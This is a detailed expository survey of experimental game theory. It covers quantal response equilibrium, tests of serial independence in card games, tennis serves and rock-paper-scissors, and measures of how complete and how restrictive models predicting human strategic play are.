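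The 2024 revision keeps only the second violation. With a prize of 80, Row should prefer Top once the chance of Left exceeds 20 percent, but the students switched at about 35 percent. Friedman and Ward now attribute the delay to a curved utility function, in which each extra chance of winning is worth less than the one before, and the same degree of curvature removes the violation in all six games. Expected utility theory does not predict such curvature when payoffs are chances of the same prize. Row players went wrong where the better action was also more likely to pay nothing, so the curvature may only reflect players avoiding a payoff of zero.

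Row players chose a best response to their stated beliefs 64 percent of the time and Column players 85 percent. Friedman and Ward predicted each student's choices twice, once with the noise in beliefs removed and once with the noise in actions removed. The predictions were off by about 11 percentage points both times for Row players, and by 13 and 16 points respectively for Column players. Predicting random choice was off by 36 points for Row and 41 for Column. Noise in beliefs mattered about as much as noise in actions, which QRE models as payoff errors.

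Asking Row players to state their beliefs made them choose the level-1 action less often. A separate group of 54 students who were never asked about beliefs showed no such change between the two halves of the session. In Friedman and Ward's data, Row's stated beliefs were about right on average, which seems to contradict the guess that Irvine's Row players expected an even split. But if the question makes people think about their opponent, stated beliefs may be more accurate than the ones that guide ordinary play.

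A study at the University of Nottingham gave people more help to best respond, with little success. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, gave 100 students eight games with three actions per player. Before choosing, the students ranked the possible pairs of payoffs from best to worst and estimated how many of ten opponents would take each action. Their answers stayed on the screen while they chose. Only 54 percent of choices were best responses to the stated beliefs, compared with the third expected from random choice. Allowing for risk aversion left the figure at 54 percent, and using the students' own rankings instead of money payoffs raised it to 57. For the 44 students who disliked unequal payoffs, using the rankings raised it from 54 to 61.

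If these failures were choice errors, about 69 percent of all choices would have to be random. But students missed the best response less often when the loss from missing it was larger, as payoff errors predict. Two other patterns suggest something more regular. When the best response could also lead to the lowest payoff in the game, the odds of choosing it fell by about 60 percent. The students also expected about half of their opponents to play the level-1 action. Level 2 was the best response to that belief, but they played level 1 more often. Like Irvine's Row players, many seem to have picked the action with the highest average payoff. These students had their own forecast of the opponent in front of them when they chose, so wrong beliefs can't be the whole reason.

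### Choosing among equilibrium concepts

Many researchers compare theories by how closely they fit average play instead of testing the assumptions of any one theory. The best-known comparison of this kind is Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura's 2008 paper, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*. Groups of eight played one of twelve games with a single mixed equilibrium for 200 rounds, with random rematching. The paper compared Nash equilibrium, logit QRE, two sampling equilibria (in which players judge from a few observations), and impulse balance equilibrium. In impulse balance equilibrium, a player who would have earned more from the other action feels an impulse toward it, losses count double, and play settles where the impulses in the two directions balance. Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, then the sampling equilibria, then QRE, and Nash last.

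Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree reanalysed the data in 2011 and corrected errors in the calculations behind that ranking. Nash still fitted clearly worst, but the other four theories performed about equally well. They also looked at other experiments and found that much of impulse balance's success came from its built-in assumption that people dislike losses. When they added the same assumption to the other theories, those theories did better than impulse balance.

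The tie makes sense because, in games with two actions, all four theories predict deviations from the Nash equilibrium in roughly the same direction. A good fit to average frequencies shows that the deviations have a direction, but not whether errors in payoffs, small samples or sensitivity to losses cause it.

Goeree and Philippos Louis's *M Equilibrium* (2021) specifies neither an error distribution nor the source of the noise. In an M equilibrium, players choose actions more often the higher the payoffs they expect from them, given their beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong, but they must rank a player's actions by expected payoff in the same order as the opponents' actual play does. M equilibrium therefore predicts regions of choices and beliefs instead of single points. In the 320-cent matching-pennies game, it allows the same choices as i.i.d. payoff errors do, but Row may believe that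 Column plays Left with any probability above 12.5 percent. Row players who expect an even split between Left and Right fit M equilibrium but not QRE, as do Column players who overestimate how often Row will choose Top. In Goeree and Louis's own experiments, M equilibrium predicted choices and stated beliefs better than the leading alternatives.

The assumption of independent payoff errors can fail even when their distribution is left unspecified. In Irvine's Game 4, Row players chose card 1 most often, then the Joker, then card 2. Given how Column players actually played, card 2 was worth the most, followed by card 1 and then the Joker. If those pooled frequencies are accurate, no beliefs can both justify Row's choices and match Column's play, because any beliefs that justify Row's choices rank card 2 last.

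## Are a player's successive choices independent?

Tests of payoff errors measure how often people choose each action, but not the order in which they choose. A mixed-strategy equilibrium requires serial independence, meaning that each choice is unrelated to earlier rounds. Errors drawn independently each round also produce serial independence, whatever their distribution, provided beliefs have stopped changing. If a player's next choice depends on earlier rounds, neither equilibrium nor independent noise around it fully describes that player.

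### Why zero-sum games give a sharp test

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose that the winner of each round gets a nickel and the loser gets nothing. Attitudes to risk can't change the prediction because there are only two results, and mild altruism or spite can't change it because both players still prefer to win. Risk attitudes, altruism and spite were the main ways to reconcile equilibrium with the results of the lopsided matching-pennies games. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, add that players have no reason to cooperate and, when the only equilibrium is mixed, no single action to settle on.

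When a player faces the same opponent repeatedly, the opponent might notice and exploit any regularity in the player's choices. *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2016) explains that the safe course is therefore to make each choice independently of the previous ones. The incentive to do so is weaker than it sounds, because every sequence of choices earns the same on average against someone who plays the equilibrium mix. A predictable player earns less only if the opponent notices the pattern.

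### Counting choices and counting runs

The frequency test compares the number of times a player chose each action with the number that equilibrium predicts. For each action, the experimenter squares the difference and divides by the predicted number, then adds up the results. If a coin lands heads 15 times in 20 tosses, the total is 25/10 + 25/10 = 5. The total for a fair coin exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

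A player who strictly alternated between heads and tails would pass this test perfectly. The runs test catches such patterns. A run is an unbroken string of the same choice, so HHTHH has three runs. If a sequence of n independent choices contains a heads and b tails, the expected number of runs is

1 + 2ab/n,

with a standard deviation of

√[2ab(2ab − n) / (n²(n − 1))].

Ten heads and ten tails should therefore form 11 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.18. A sequence with 15 runs is (15 − 11)/2.18, or about 1.8, standard deviations above that average. A result at least that far from 11 in either direction has a probability of about 7 percent, so the test does not quite reject independence at the 5 percent level. Strict alternation gives 20 runs, which is 4.1 standard deviations above the average.

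When an experimenter tests many players at the 5 percent level, about one in twenty will fail by luck even if all of them follow the theory. Counting failures is the simplest way to judge the whole group. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), also use two more sensitive methods. One adds up the players' chi-squared statistics and compares the sum with what chance would produce. The other checks whether the players' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if every player follows the theory. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the theory is true. A pile-up of p-values at one end counts against the theory even when few players fail individually.

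### Fifty students and a Joker

Barry O'Neill published the classic experiment in 1987. The game is the same as the first Irvine card game but with a third number card, so each player chooses an Ace, Two, Three or Joker. In equilibrium, each player chooses the Joker 40 percent of the time and each number card 20 percent. Twenty-five fixed pairs of students each played 105 rounds.

On average, students in one role chose the Joker 36 percent of the time and those in the other role 43 percent, close to the predicted 40 percent, but individual rates ranged from 16 to 72 percent. Applied to the counts that Walker and Wooders report, the frequency test rejects a 40 percent Joker rate for 18 of the 50 students, where chance would produce two or three rejections.

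The order of the students' choices also departed from equilibrium, mostly because they switched too often for their choices to be independent. One student chose the Joker 43 times in 105 rounds, almost exactly as often as equilibrium prescribes, but the choices formed 68 runs (unbroken sequences of Jokers or of number cards) instead of the 52 expected under independence. Walker and Wooders rejected independence for 15 of the 50 students, 13 of whom had too many runs. If all 50 had chosen independently, the probability of p-values as unevenly distributed as theirs would be about 1 in 140,000.

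Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalyzed O'Neill's data in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found that several students' choices also depended significantly on their opponents' past moves. They concluded that the students didn't expect their opponents to play the equilibrium. Someone who thought an opponent was choosing at random would have no reason to study the opponent's past moves. Brown and Rosenthal found no sign that the students came closer to equilibrium with experience.

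### Tennis serves

Students might lack practice at being unpredictable, so Walker and Wooders studied professional tennis players. A player serves to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver does better by guessing the direction correctly. They recorded about 3,000 first serves from videotapes of ten important men's matches. They treated each combination of server and side of the court as a separate game, which gave them four games per match.

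The frequency test is impossible in tennis because nobody knows the payoffs, which depend on both players' skills. But equilibrium predicts that a server wins equally often in both directions, because otherwise the server would serve more to the better side. Whether the win rates are equal depends on how the receiver plays. O'Neill's students should likewise have won equally often with the Joker and with a number card, so Walker and Wooders could apply the same tests to the students and the tennis players.

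| | O'Neill's students | Tennis servers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences tested | 50 | 40 |
| Failures expected by chance | 2.5 | 2 |
| Win rates significantly unequal | 10 | 1 |
| Significantly too many runs | 13 | 3 |
| Significantly too few runs | 2 | 2 |

The servers' win rates fit the theory well, but the test could have missed moderate errors by the receivers. In a numerical example that resembles the tennis data, receivers should guess left two thirds of the time. If they guessed left only half the time, the pooled test would reject equal win rates in 58 percent of samples. The order of serves fits the theory less well. The test of independence rejected only five servers' sequences individually, but the p-values taken together indicate too much switching, a result with a probability of about one in a thousand if serves were independent.

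A much larger dataset confirmed both results for men. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used ball-tracking records of nearly 500,000 serves in more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates were still equal in both directions. Women's fitted this pattern less closely, but they fitted it well when the receiver ranked in the top half. An earlier version of the study, *Nash at Wimbledon* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2016), rejected independence for both men and women because they switched direction too often. Women switched more than men, and lower-ranked men more than higher-ranked men.

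Excessive switching in tennis may not be a mistake, though. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, argue that muscle memory can make a serve easier or harder to repeat, and that receivers may return better when a serve comes to the same place twice. If so, each serve changes the payoffs of later ones, and equilibrium choices can depend on earlier choices. Equilibrium theory predicts serial independence only in games that stay the same from round to round, as O'Neill's did.

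Anderson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most top players are not in equilibrium. They added the score, the two previous serve directions and serves aimed at the receiver's body to the analysis, and found that most of the elite players they studied were more likely to win with some serve directions than others. They estimate that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent by always choosing the best direction. That figure assumes Djokovic would not adapt, and they advise against playing this way because receivers would learn the pattern. Their result still weakens the case that professionals play the equilibrium, because tests that treat every point as the same game can average away differences that depend on the previous serve.

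### Footballers in the laboratory

Penalty kicks in football come closest to the theory. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that kickers scored equally often in each direction and that their successive choices were independent. The professionals in his data had each taken part in at least 30 penalties over five years, so their kicks were often weeks apart. Independence is probably easier to achieve at that interval than when choices are twenty seconds apart. Gauriot and colleagues also point out that Palacios-Huerta ignored differences between the goalkeepers each kicker faced.

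In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers also played close to equilibrium in abstract laboratory games, including O'Neill's. If that were right, the skill of being unpredictable would carry over from football to card games, and students' deviations would reflect inexperience. But Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not replicate the result in 2010. That year Wooders reanalysed the original data and argued that it was inconsistent with equilibrium, partly because professionals who had overplayed a card in the first half of a session tended to underplay it in the second. Their overall frequencies were close to equilibrium because the two halves offset each other, but their later choices depended on their earlier ones. Experience seems to help in the sport where people acquired it, and there is little sign that it helps elsewhere.

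### Rock-paper-scissors

The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each action a third of the time, independently of earlier choices. In *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, Ganzfried (2023) applied a frequency test and a runs test adapted to three actions to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds against a computer. He set the threshold for each test at 2.5 percent, so that someone playing the equilibrium strategy would fail at least one test no more than 5 percent of the time. Twenty-seven people failed the frequency test and 178 failed the runs test, including 10 who failed both. Ganzfried concludes that the other 305 were following the equilibrium strategy.

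That conclusion is too strong, because 50 rounds are too few to detect most habits. Consider a player who repeats the previous choice a quarter of the time instead of a third, and otherwise picks either of the other actions with equal probability. After this player chooses rock, scissors wins against the next choice 37.5 percent of the time and loses 25 percent of the time, which gives a clear advantage to an opponent who knows the habit. The player would make about 38 runs in 50 rounds, compared with 34 for a random player, but Ganzfried's test needs roughly 42 to reject independence. The test would fail to detect the habit about nine times in ten, and would need about 290 rounds to detect it four times in five.

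More rounds would not help detect some other patterns. Suppose a player repeats a choice exactly a third of the time but always switches in the same direction, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The frequencies and the number of runs both match the equilibrium prediction, yet this player never chooses scissors right after rock, so an opponent who played paper after each rock would never lose those rounds.

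As a group, the 500 did not play randomly. If they had, at most about 25 would be expected to fail, but 195 did. However, they were trying to beat the computer rather than follow the equilibrium, and patterned play may have been a sensible way to win.

Dependence on the past is easier to see in a longer experiment. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students at Zhejiang University play 300 rounds each in groups of six, paired at random each round. A tie paid 1 and a win paid between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group. Overall, the students chose rock 36 percent of the time, paper 33 percent and scissors 32 percent, close to equilibrium. But most of the groups drifted in a cycle, from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to scissors and back to rock. Each cycle took about 30 to 55 rounds on average.

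The cycles came from a simple reaction to the last result. Winners tended to repeat their choice. When a win paid 2 or more, losers tended to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent's last choice. Using the measured frequencies of these reactions, Wang and colleagues' model predicted the speed of the cycles well at every prize. The model also predicts that each player will choose each action a third of the time, so no test of how often players chose each action could distinguish them from equilibrium players. When the model used only the link between each player's own successive choices, it predicted almost no cycling.

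Frey and Goldstone (2012), in *Cyclic game dynamics driven by iterated reasoning*, found stronger dependence in a game where players choose from 24 numbers in a circle and each number beats only the one just below it. Quantal response equilibrium, like Nash equilibrium, predicts that players will choose all 24 equally often and at random. Instead, the 123 students usually chose a number four to eight places ahead of their own previous choice, and groups moved round the circle together. This pattern is clear evidence against independent errors, and the students earned more with it than they would have by choosing at random.

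### What an effect of the last choice can mean

Teo counts an effect of a player's last choice on the next as one sign of structure, and experimenters can check for it with a lag test. The experiments on cards and rock-paper-scissors show that such dependence is common. But finding it doesn't identify its cause, and choices may still be dependent when the test detects nothing.

Poor randomising is the most obvious cause of dependence between successive choices. People who try to produce random sequences generally switch too often, as psychologists have found since at least the early 1970s, and O'Neill's students did the same. Students in the Zhejiang experiment instead tended to repeat their last choice too often, especially when the prize for winning was small.

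Learning can also make successive choices dependent, even in a player with no computational limits. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul in which 411 people each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 computer programs. Some of the programs followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, such as playing whatever beat the person's previous choice. A perfect player facing that rule would cycle through rock, scissors and paper, and would win about nine rounds in ten. Each choice would follow from the one before, so the lag test would show very strong dependence. The actual players detected and exploited such patterns only to a limited extent.

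Learning also appears to link rounds in games between people. Mookherjee and Sopher had economics students in Delhi play zero-sum games with four or six actions for 40 rounds against the same opponent. Their choices followed the average payoffs each action had brought them so far. Models in which players respond to how often the opponent has chosen each action fitted the data less well. Doubling the stakes made no material difference.

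Pooling data from different people can make choices appear to depend on earlier ones when nobody's do. Suppose half the players choose Top 80 percent of the time and half choose it 20 percent of the time, all independently. Someone who has just chosen Top probably belongs to the first half. In the pooled data, players therefore choose Top 68 percent of the time after Top and 32 percent of the time after Bottom. In a regression on these data, choosing Top would appear to make a person 36 percentage points more likely to choose it again.

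The bias from pooling is always positive, so it can also hide excessive switching. O'Neill's students switched between the Joker and the number cards in 50 percent of rounds. Players choosing independently would have switched in 47.7 percent of rounds if they all had the average Joker rate, but in 46 percent if they had the students' differing rates. Pooling thus hides more than two fifths of the excess switching.

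Nathaniel Wilcox showed in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (2006) that the same problem distorts comparisons between models of learning. Some models assume that people repeat what has paid off, and others that they form beliefs about their opponents. Someone who likes Top will choose it often and collect most of their winnings from it, so a record of past winnings, unlike a record of the opponent's choices, helps identify that person's lasting habits. If an experimenter fits one set of parameters to everyone, the first kind of model gains an advantage by capturing differences between people that have nothing to do with learning. This bias may affect the Delhi results, where early rounds seemed to influence the students' choices throughout the game, as they would if the students had different habits from the start.

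Estimating each person's average choice separately removes this bias but introduces a smaller one. In a sequence of ten heads and ten tails, each head can be followed by any of nine other heads or ten tails. A player who chooses independently will therefore switch slightly more than half the time, which looks like a negative effect of the previous choice of about 5 percentage points. The runs test avoids this problem because it calculates the expected number of runs from each player's own counts of heads and tails.

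### Separating habit from learning

An experiment can distinguish these causes by controlling what players can learn. In one part, people could play several hundred rounds against a program that tries to predict their choices, without seeing any results until the end. They would have a reason to be unpredictable but nothing to learn from, so any dependence between their choices would come from poor randomising or habit. In another part, they would see every result and play against a program that follows one rule, then switches to another without warning. Habits would persist after the switch, whereas learned responses would adjust.

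Several hundred rounds per person would also let the experimenter test each person separately, so pooling couldn't affect the results. The tests should include the opponent's last choice and the last result as well as the player's own last choice, since the Zhejiang cycles came from reactions to winning and losing. Brockbank and Vul's experiment comes close to the second part, with 300 rounds against programs whose rules the experimenters knew. But every program had a pattern players could exploit, so dependence on past rounds was often the right strategy. Their data alone can't show how much people would have depended on past rounds if doing so had gained them nothing.

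## How much of the deviation can be predicted from the game?

When people play a game only once, a forecaster has no earlier rounds to learn from and must predict from the payoff table. Teo's first signature of structure, a regression of the residual on features of the game, applies here.

But the regression can't distinguish a structured residual from payoff errors. If the Row players in the lopsided matching-pennies games had played a logit QRE with a λ of 0.02, a test comparing 25 players of the 44-cent game with 25 players of the 320-cent game would reject independence about 90% of the time.

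The experimenter could subtract the QRE prediction instead of the Nash prediction, but large samples cause a different problem. One recent experiment collected 93,460 choices. If an experimenter split them in half by some feature of the games, a difference of 0.64 percentage points between the halves' average residuals would be enough to reject independence. No model of behaviour is that accurate everywhere, so a test with that many choices would reject every model, whether it is badly wrong or almost right. It is more useful to ask how much of the residual a model can predict in games that weren't used to fit it.

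### The error no model can remove

Even a perfect forecaster makes errors, because experiments use samples. Suppose 70 percent of a population would choose action A in some game, and 40 people play it. The share who choose A varies from sample to sample with a variance of

0.7 × 0.3 / 40 = 0.00525,

which is a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A forecaster who knew the true figure of 70 percent would still have an average squared error of 0.00525, and no model can do better except by luck. With 400 players the floor would be a tenth as high. An average squared error of 0.006 is therefore nearly perfect in an experiment with 40 players per game and poor in one with 400.

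Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, built this floor into a score. A model's completeness is

(error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error).

A model that predicts no better than guessing scores 0 percent, and one that captures everything predictable scores 100 percent. The lowest achievable error depends on what the forecaster knows. If the forecaster knows only the payoffs, differences between people count as unpredictable.

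An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), shows why the raw error can mislead. It uses data from 179 students on the sure amounts they considered as good as various gambles. Predicting that each amount would equal the gamble's average payoff gave a mean squared error of 103.8. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people weigh probabilities in a distorted but regular way, reduced it to 67.4. The lowest achievable error was about 65.6, so the theory was 95 percent complete even though its error was still large.

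The estimate of 65.6 came from a lookup table. For each gamble, the table lists the average answer of the people in one part of the data, and that average is the prediction for everyone else. If enough people have valued each gamble, no rule that uses only the gamble's prizes and probabilities can predict noticeably better.

Fudenberg and colleagues also applied the measure to predictions of 23,137 first choices in 486 games with three actions per player, where random guessing is wrong two thirds of the time. They used a form of level-k thinking in which players respond to a mixture of all lower levels. With its parameter fitted to the data, this model always predicted the level-1 action.

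| Games | Model wrong | Lookup table wrong | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action is always worse than another | 49% | 41% | 68% |
| Level-k players miss the outcome with the highest total payoff | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| Level-1 action is far better than the others against random play | 28% | 27% | 97% |

The model made fewer errors in the second group of games than in the first, but it was no more complete, because play in the second group was also easier to predict. The last row shows how much the score depends on the choice of games. An experimenter who ran only games like those in the last row would conclude that one step of reasoning explains almost everything.

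Fudenberg and colleagues split the choices at random, so the same games appeared in both the fitting data and the test data. Their scores show how much of the information in a payoff table a theory uses, but not whether anyone could have predicted play in a new game, for which a lookup table has no entry.

### 2,416 games, each played once

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of that kind in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They randomly generated 1,208 two-by-two games with payoffs from 1 to 50 cents, and counted each game twice, once from each player's side. They recruited 4,900 Americans online. The 4,673 who finished each played 20 games, with a new opponent every time, and saw no results until the end. Each participant received $2 plus the payoff from one randomly chosen game, so each game added at most 2.5 cents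 to a participant's expected pay.

Zhu and colleagues did not sample games neutrally. They left out games with no equilibrium in fixed choices, such as matching pennies. They also generated more games of each type in which neither player has an action that is always best (22 per type, against 3 when both players have one), because games with such actions would otherwise have dominated the data.

One example from the experiment shows how the models differ. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

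| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| **B** | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

Column never does worse with C than with D. If Row ever plays A, Column strictly prefers C, and Row's best response to C is B. Row therefore plays B with certainty in every Nash equilibrium. A level-1 Row player expects Column to choose at random, so B's expected payoff of 24.5 cents is only slightly higher than A's 23.5 cents. A sufficiently risk-averse level-1 player chooses A, because B's worst payoff is lower. A level-2 Row player expects Column to play C and so plays B.

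Zhu and colleagues used the logit formula to add payoff errors to each kind of reasoning, which gave a predicted share for each. They represented risk aversion with the utility function U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α, in which each extra cent is worth less than the one before. They fitted every model to most of the games and measured its errors on others. The squared errors below come from a preprint by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), and the completeness scores come from the published paper where it reports them.

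| Model | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.1625 | 22% |
| Even split in every game | 0.0875 | 0% |
| Logit QRE with one λ | 0.0269 | 76.5% |
| Level 1 with payoff errors and risk aversion | 0.0218 | 82% |
| Level 2 with payoff errors, risk aversion and a separate λ for the opponent | 0.0182 | 86% |
| Level 1 with risk aversion and a λ that varies with the game | 0.0145 | 91% |
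| Mixture of levels, with all noise parameters varying with the game | 0.0096 | 97% |
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 100% by definition |

The score for Nash equilibrium was 24 percent in the preprint, and both figures overstate how well it predicts. For the other models, Zhu and colleagues averaged two scores, one based on squared error and one on R², which here measures how closely predicted and observed shares move together. For Nash equilibrium, the preprint used only the R² score. The equilibrium's squared error is nearly twice that of assuming an even split in every game, which would make its completeness about minus 94 percent.

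Equilibrium does so badly because it usually predicts that everyone will choose the same action. If equilibrium predicts B and 70 percent of players choose it, the forecast of 100 percent has a squared error of 0.09, while a forecast of 50 percent has a squared error of 0.04. The 100 percent forecast is better only when more than 75 percent of players choose the equilibrium action.

### How much of the residual is predictable

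The residual is observed play minus the equilibrium prediction, so 0.1625 is also the residual's average squared size in these games. The table therefore shows how much of the residual a forecaster could have predicted from the payoffs.

The part due to sampling can be worked out from the published figures. Each game had about 38.7 choices on average, and the observed shares had an average squared distance of 0.0875 from one half. If D is the same average for the true shares, then

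0.0875 = D + (0.25 − D)/38.7,

because sampling adds a variance of p(1 − p)/38.7 to each game, and p(1 − p) equals 0.25 minus the squared distance of p from one half. This gives a D of about 0.083 and a sampling variance of about 0.0043. The squared residual then divides up roughly as follows:

- A logit QRE with one λ for all games removes 83 percent.
- The neural network removes another 12 percent.
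- Sampling error accounts for just under 3 percent.
- A little under 2 percent remains, which the network could not predict.

So the payoffs predict almost all of the deviation from equilibrium, but i.i.d. payoff errors would produce most of what they predict. In these data, a regression of the residual on game features would overwhelmingly reject independence, mainly because of the 83 percent that requires no structure in the errors. The evidence for structure in the errors is in the 12 percent.

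Risk aversion and wrong beliefs about opponents explain some of the QRE's error. Adding risk aversion lowers the error from 0.0269 to 0.0251, and letting players misjudge how precise their opponents are lowers it to 0.0183. A level-2 model with the same additions has almost the same error, 0.0182, so a good fit to average play does not show how people reason. The same was true in Selten and Chmura's comparison of equilibrium concepts.

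All these figures describe groups. For a single choice, someone who knew the true share in every game would still face an average variance of about 0.167, compared with 0.25 for someone who knew nothing. So the payoffs account for about a third of the variation in individual choices. The rest comes from lasting differences between people and inconsistency within each person, which an experiment can't separate if nobody plays the same game twice.

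### A neural network as the ceiling

Zhu and colleagues used a neural network because a lookup table cannot predict games outside the training data. The network is a flexible function that takes a game's eight payoffs and returns the share expected to choose A. It contains no game theory and learns whatever pattern in the payoffs best predicts the shares in the training games.

Fudenberg and colleagues point out that an algorithm like this network gives only a lower bound on the best achievable accuracy. A better forecast may be possible because the network may miss a regularity that is rare in its training games. A completeness score that treats the network as perfect therefore overstates every model's completeness.

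In this case the bias is small. The sampling floor of 0.0043 gives an independent estimate of the ceiling, and by that estimate the network is about 96 percent complete. The score for level 1 with payoff errors and risk aversion falls from 82 to 79 percent, and that for the best model with varying parameters falls from 97 to about 94. The network also did better than a repeat of the experiment would have done. A second group of about 39 people playing each game would have produced shares that differed from the first group's by an average squared error of 0.0086, because both groups have sampling error.

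The floor holds for any forecaster who sees only the payoffs. A forecaster who also knew the players' nationality, experience or past choices could predict more.

### When the noise depends on the game

Models with fixed parameters reached 86 percent, and most of the remaining gain came from letting λ vary with the game. Zhu and colleagues used a small neural network to compute the λ in the logit formula from each game's payoffs.

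Experimenters who estimate a new λ for each game fit it to that game's data, but this network must predict λ for games outside its training data. It can succeed only if the amount of noise depends on the payoffs.

Noise that depends on the game counts as structure, even though each error may still be random. If payoff errors are i.i.d. with the same distribution in every game, λ is the same in every game. If λ instead varies and we can predict it from the payoff table, errors are larger in some games than in others, and we can forecast how far play will be from a best response. These errors also don't have the fixed distribution that cyclic monotonicity assumes.

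However, calling this variation noise is an interpretation. In a level-1 model, the payoffs determine which action looks better, and λ determines only how many people choose it. Suppose people avoid the better-looking action in certain games because it leaves the other player with almost nothing. The model doesn't include that motive, so its estimate of λ for those games would be low, and we would mistake deliberate choices for erratic ones. Zhu and colleagues propose, with their index of game complexity, that difficulty makes the better-looking action less popular. The high scores show that its popularity is predictable, but not that difficulty is what lowers it.

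### Could the model have fitted anything?

A model can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to match whatever people do. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (2026), Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure this by fitting a model to invented data. They draw many random patterns of behaviour, subject to a few minimal conditions, and find the version of the model that comes closest to each. Restrictiveness is

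average error of the best-fitting version / average error of a naive guess.

A model's restrictiveness is 1 if it fits random data no better than guessing, and 0 if it can fit any data. A good theory scores high on both completeness and restrictiveness, since it matches what people do and would not have matched most other things they might have done.

Cumulative prospect theory is very flexible for gambles with two prizes. Its restrictiveness there is only 0.28, so its 95 percent completeness is less impressive than it first seemed. For gambles with six prizes, its restrictiveness is 0.83, so a model's flexibility depends on the task as well as the formula.

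Models of play in games are much more restrictive. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang tested three of them on 466 games with three actions per player. The only condition on the invented data was that an action that is always worst be chosen at most a third of the time, and one that is always best at least a third of the time.

| Model | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of levels, no payoff errors | 1 | 0.992 | 43.6% |
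| Level 1 with payoff errors | 1 | 0.970 | 72.7% |
| Mixture of levels with payoff errors | 2 | 0.971 | 72.9% |

A level-1 model with a single λ captures nearly three quarters of the predictable variation, and it would have fitted almost no other pattern of behaviour. Zhu and colleagues' version without risk aversion captured a similar 77.5 percent on different games. Adding higher levels of reasoning barely improved the predictions in the three-action games.

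The models with game-dependent noise are harder to judge, but a simple case helps. Suppose a level-1 model may choose any positive λ separately for each two-action game, and the observed shares are random numbers between 0 and 100 percent. In about half the games, most people choose the action that looks better at level 1, and the model can match the share exactly. In the others, the best it can do is a λ near zero, which predicts an even split. Its average error is half that of guessing, so its restrictiveness is 0.5, compared with nearly 1 for the same model with one λ. The models that Zhu and colleagues fitted are less flexible than this, because the network must use one rule for all the games. But their 91 to 97 percent comes partly from flexibility that the 82 percent model lacks.

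### Predicting new games and new people

Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, had already used machine learning to find what existing models miss. They trained an algorithm on past experiments with three-action games and examined the games where it predicted the most common action correctly and the models did not. This led them to add risk aversion to the level-1 model, which improved its predictions. They then had a computer design 200 games in which the improved model should do badly, and paid people to play them. The best predictions came from a hybrid that uses a few features of each game to choose between two simple models.

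Like the varying λ in the larger experiment, the hybrid performs well because no single rule works in all games. Fudenberg and Liang tested their predictions on games they had left out of the fitting, so the choice between the two models was also a prediction.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 new participants. Models fitted to the first experiment predicted the second about as well as they predicted held-out games in the first. The level-1 model with fixed parameters had a squared error of 0.0203, and the mixture of levels with game-dependent noise had 0.0081. The neural network's reported error and standard error are identical to those in the first experiment, so that entry may be a copy and not a new result. The test was mild because the new games came from the same program and the new participants came from the same pool of American online workers.

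Flexible models may do worse after a larger change of setting. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang cite work on gambles by Isaiah Andrews and others, in which black-box algorithms transferred to new settings less well than economic models did.

A related problem is that a theory's completeness is calculated with the parameter values that best fit the data, whereas someone predicting a new experiment has to use values from earlier ones. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, therefore uses published estimates. With those estimates, prospect theory kept 66 percent of its fitted completeness for gambles, expected utility theory kept 85 percent, and a theory based on fear of disappointment kept 3 percent.

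Einsiedler did not test models of games, which have a mixed record. In Capra's experiment, a λ from an earlier study of a different game predicted prices. But Camerer, Ho and Chong recommended an average of 1.5 steps for their model in which people differ in their steps of reasoning, and when Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated that average from their ten datasets, the 99 percent interval was 0.51 to 0.59.

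Predicting what a particular person will do in a new game is harder than predicting a group's average. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) describes a method that assigns each person a type based on their choices in several games, then uses the type to predict their choice in another game. The method's error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on other people's choices in the game being predicted. Copying a randomly chosen participant gave 1.43 times the machine-learning model's error, and guessing uniformly gave 1.73 times. On the completeness scale, with the machine-learning model as the ceiling and uniform guessing as the baseline, the method scores about 85 percent. That is probably too high, because the figure uses whichever number of type dimensions worked best in each game, and the games may have appeared in the training text of the language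 model behind the method.

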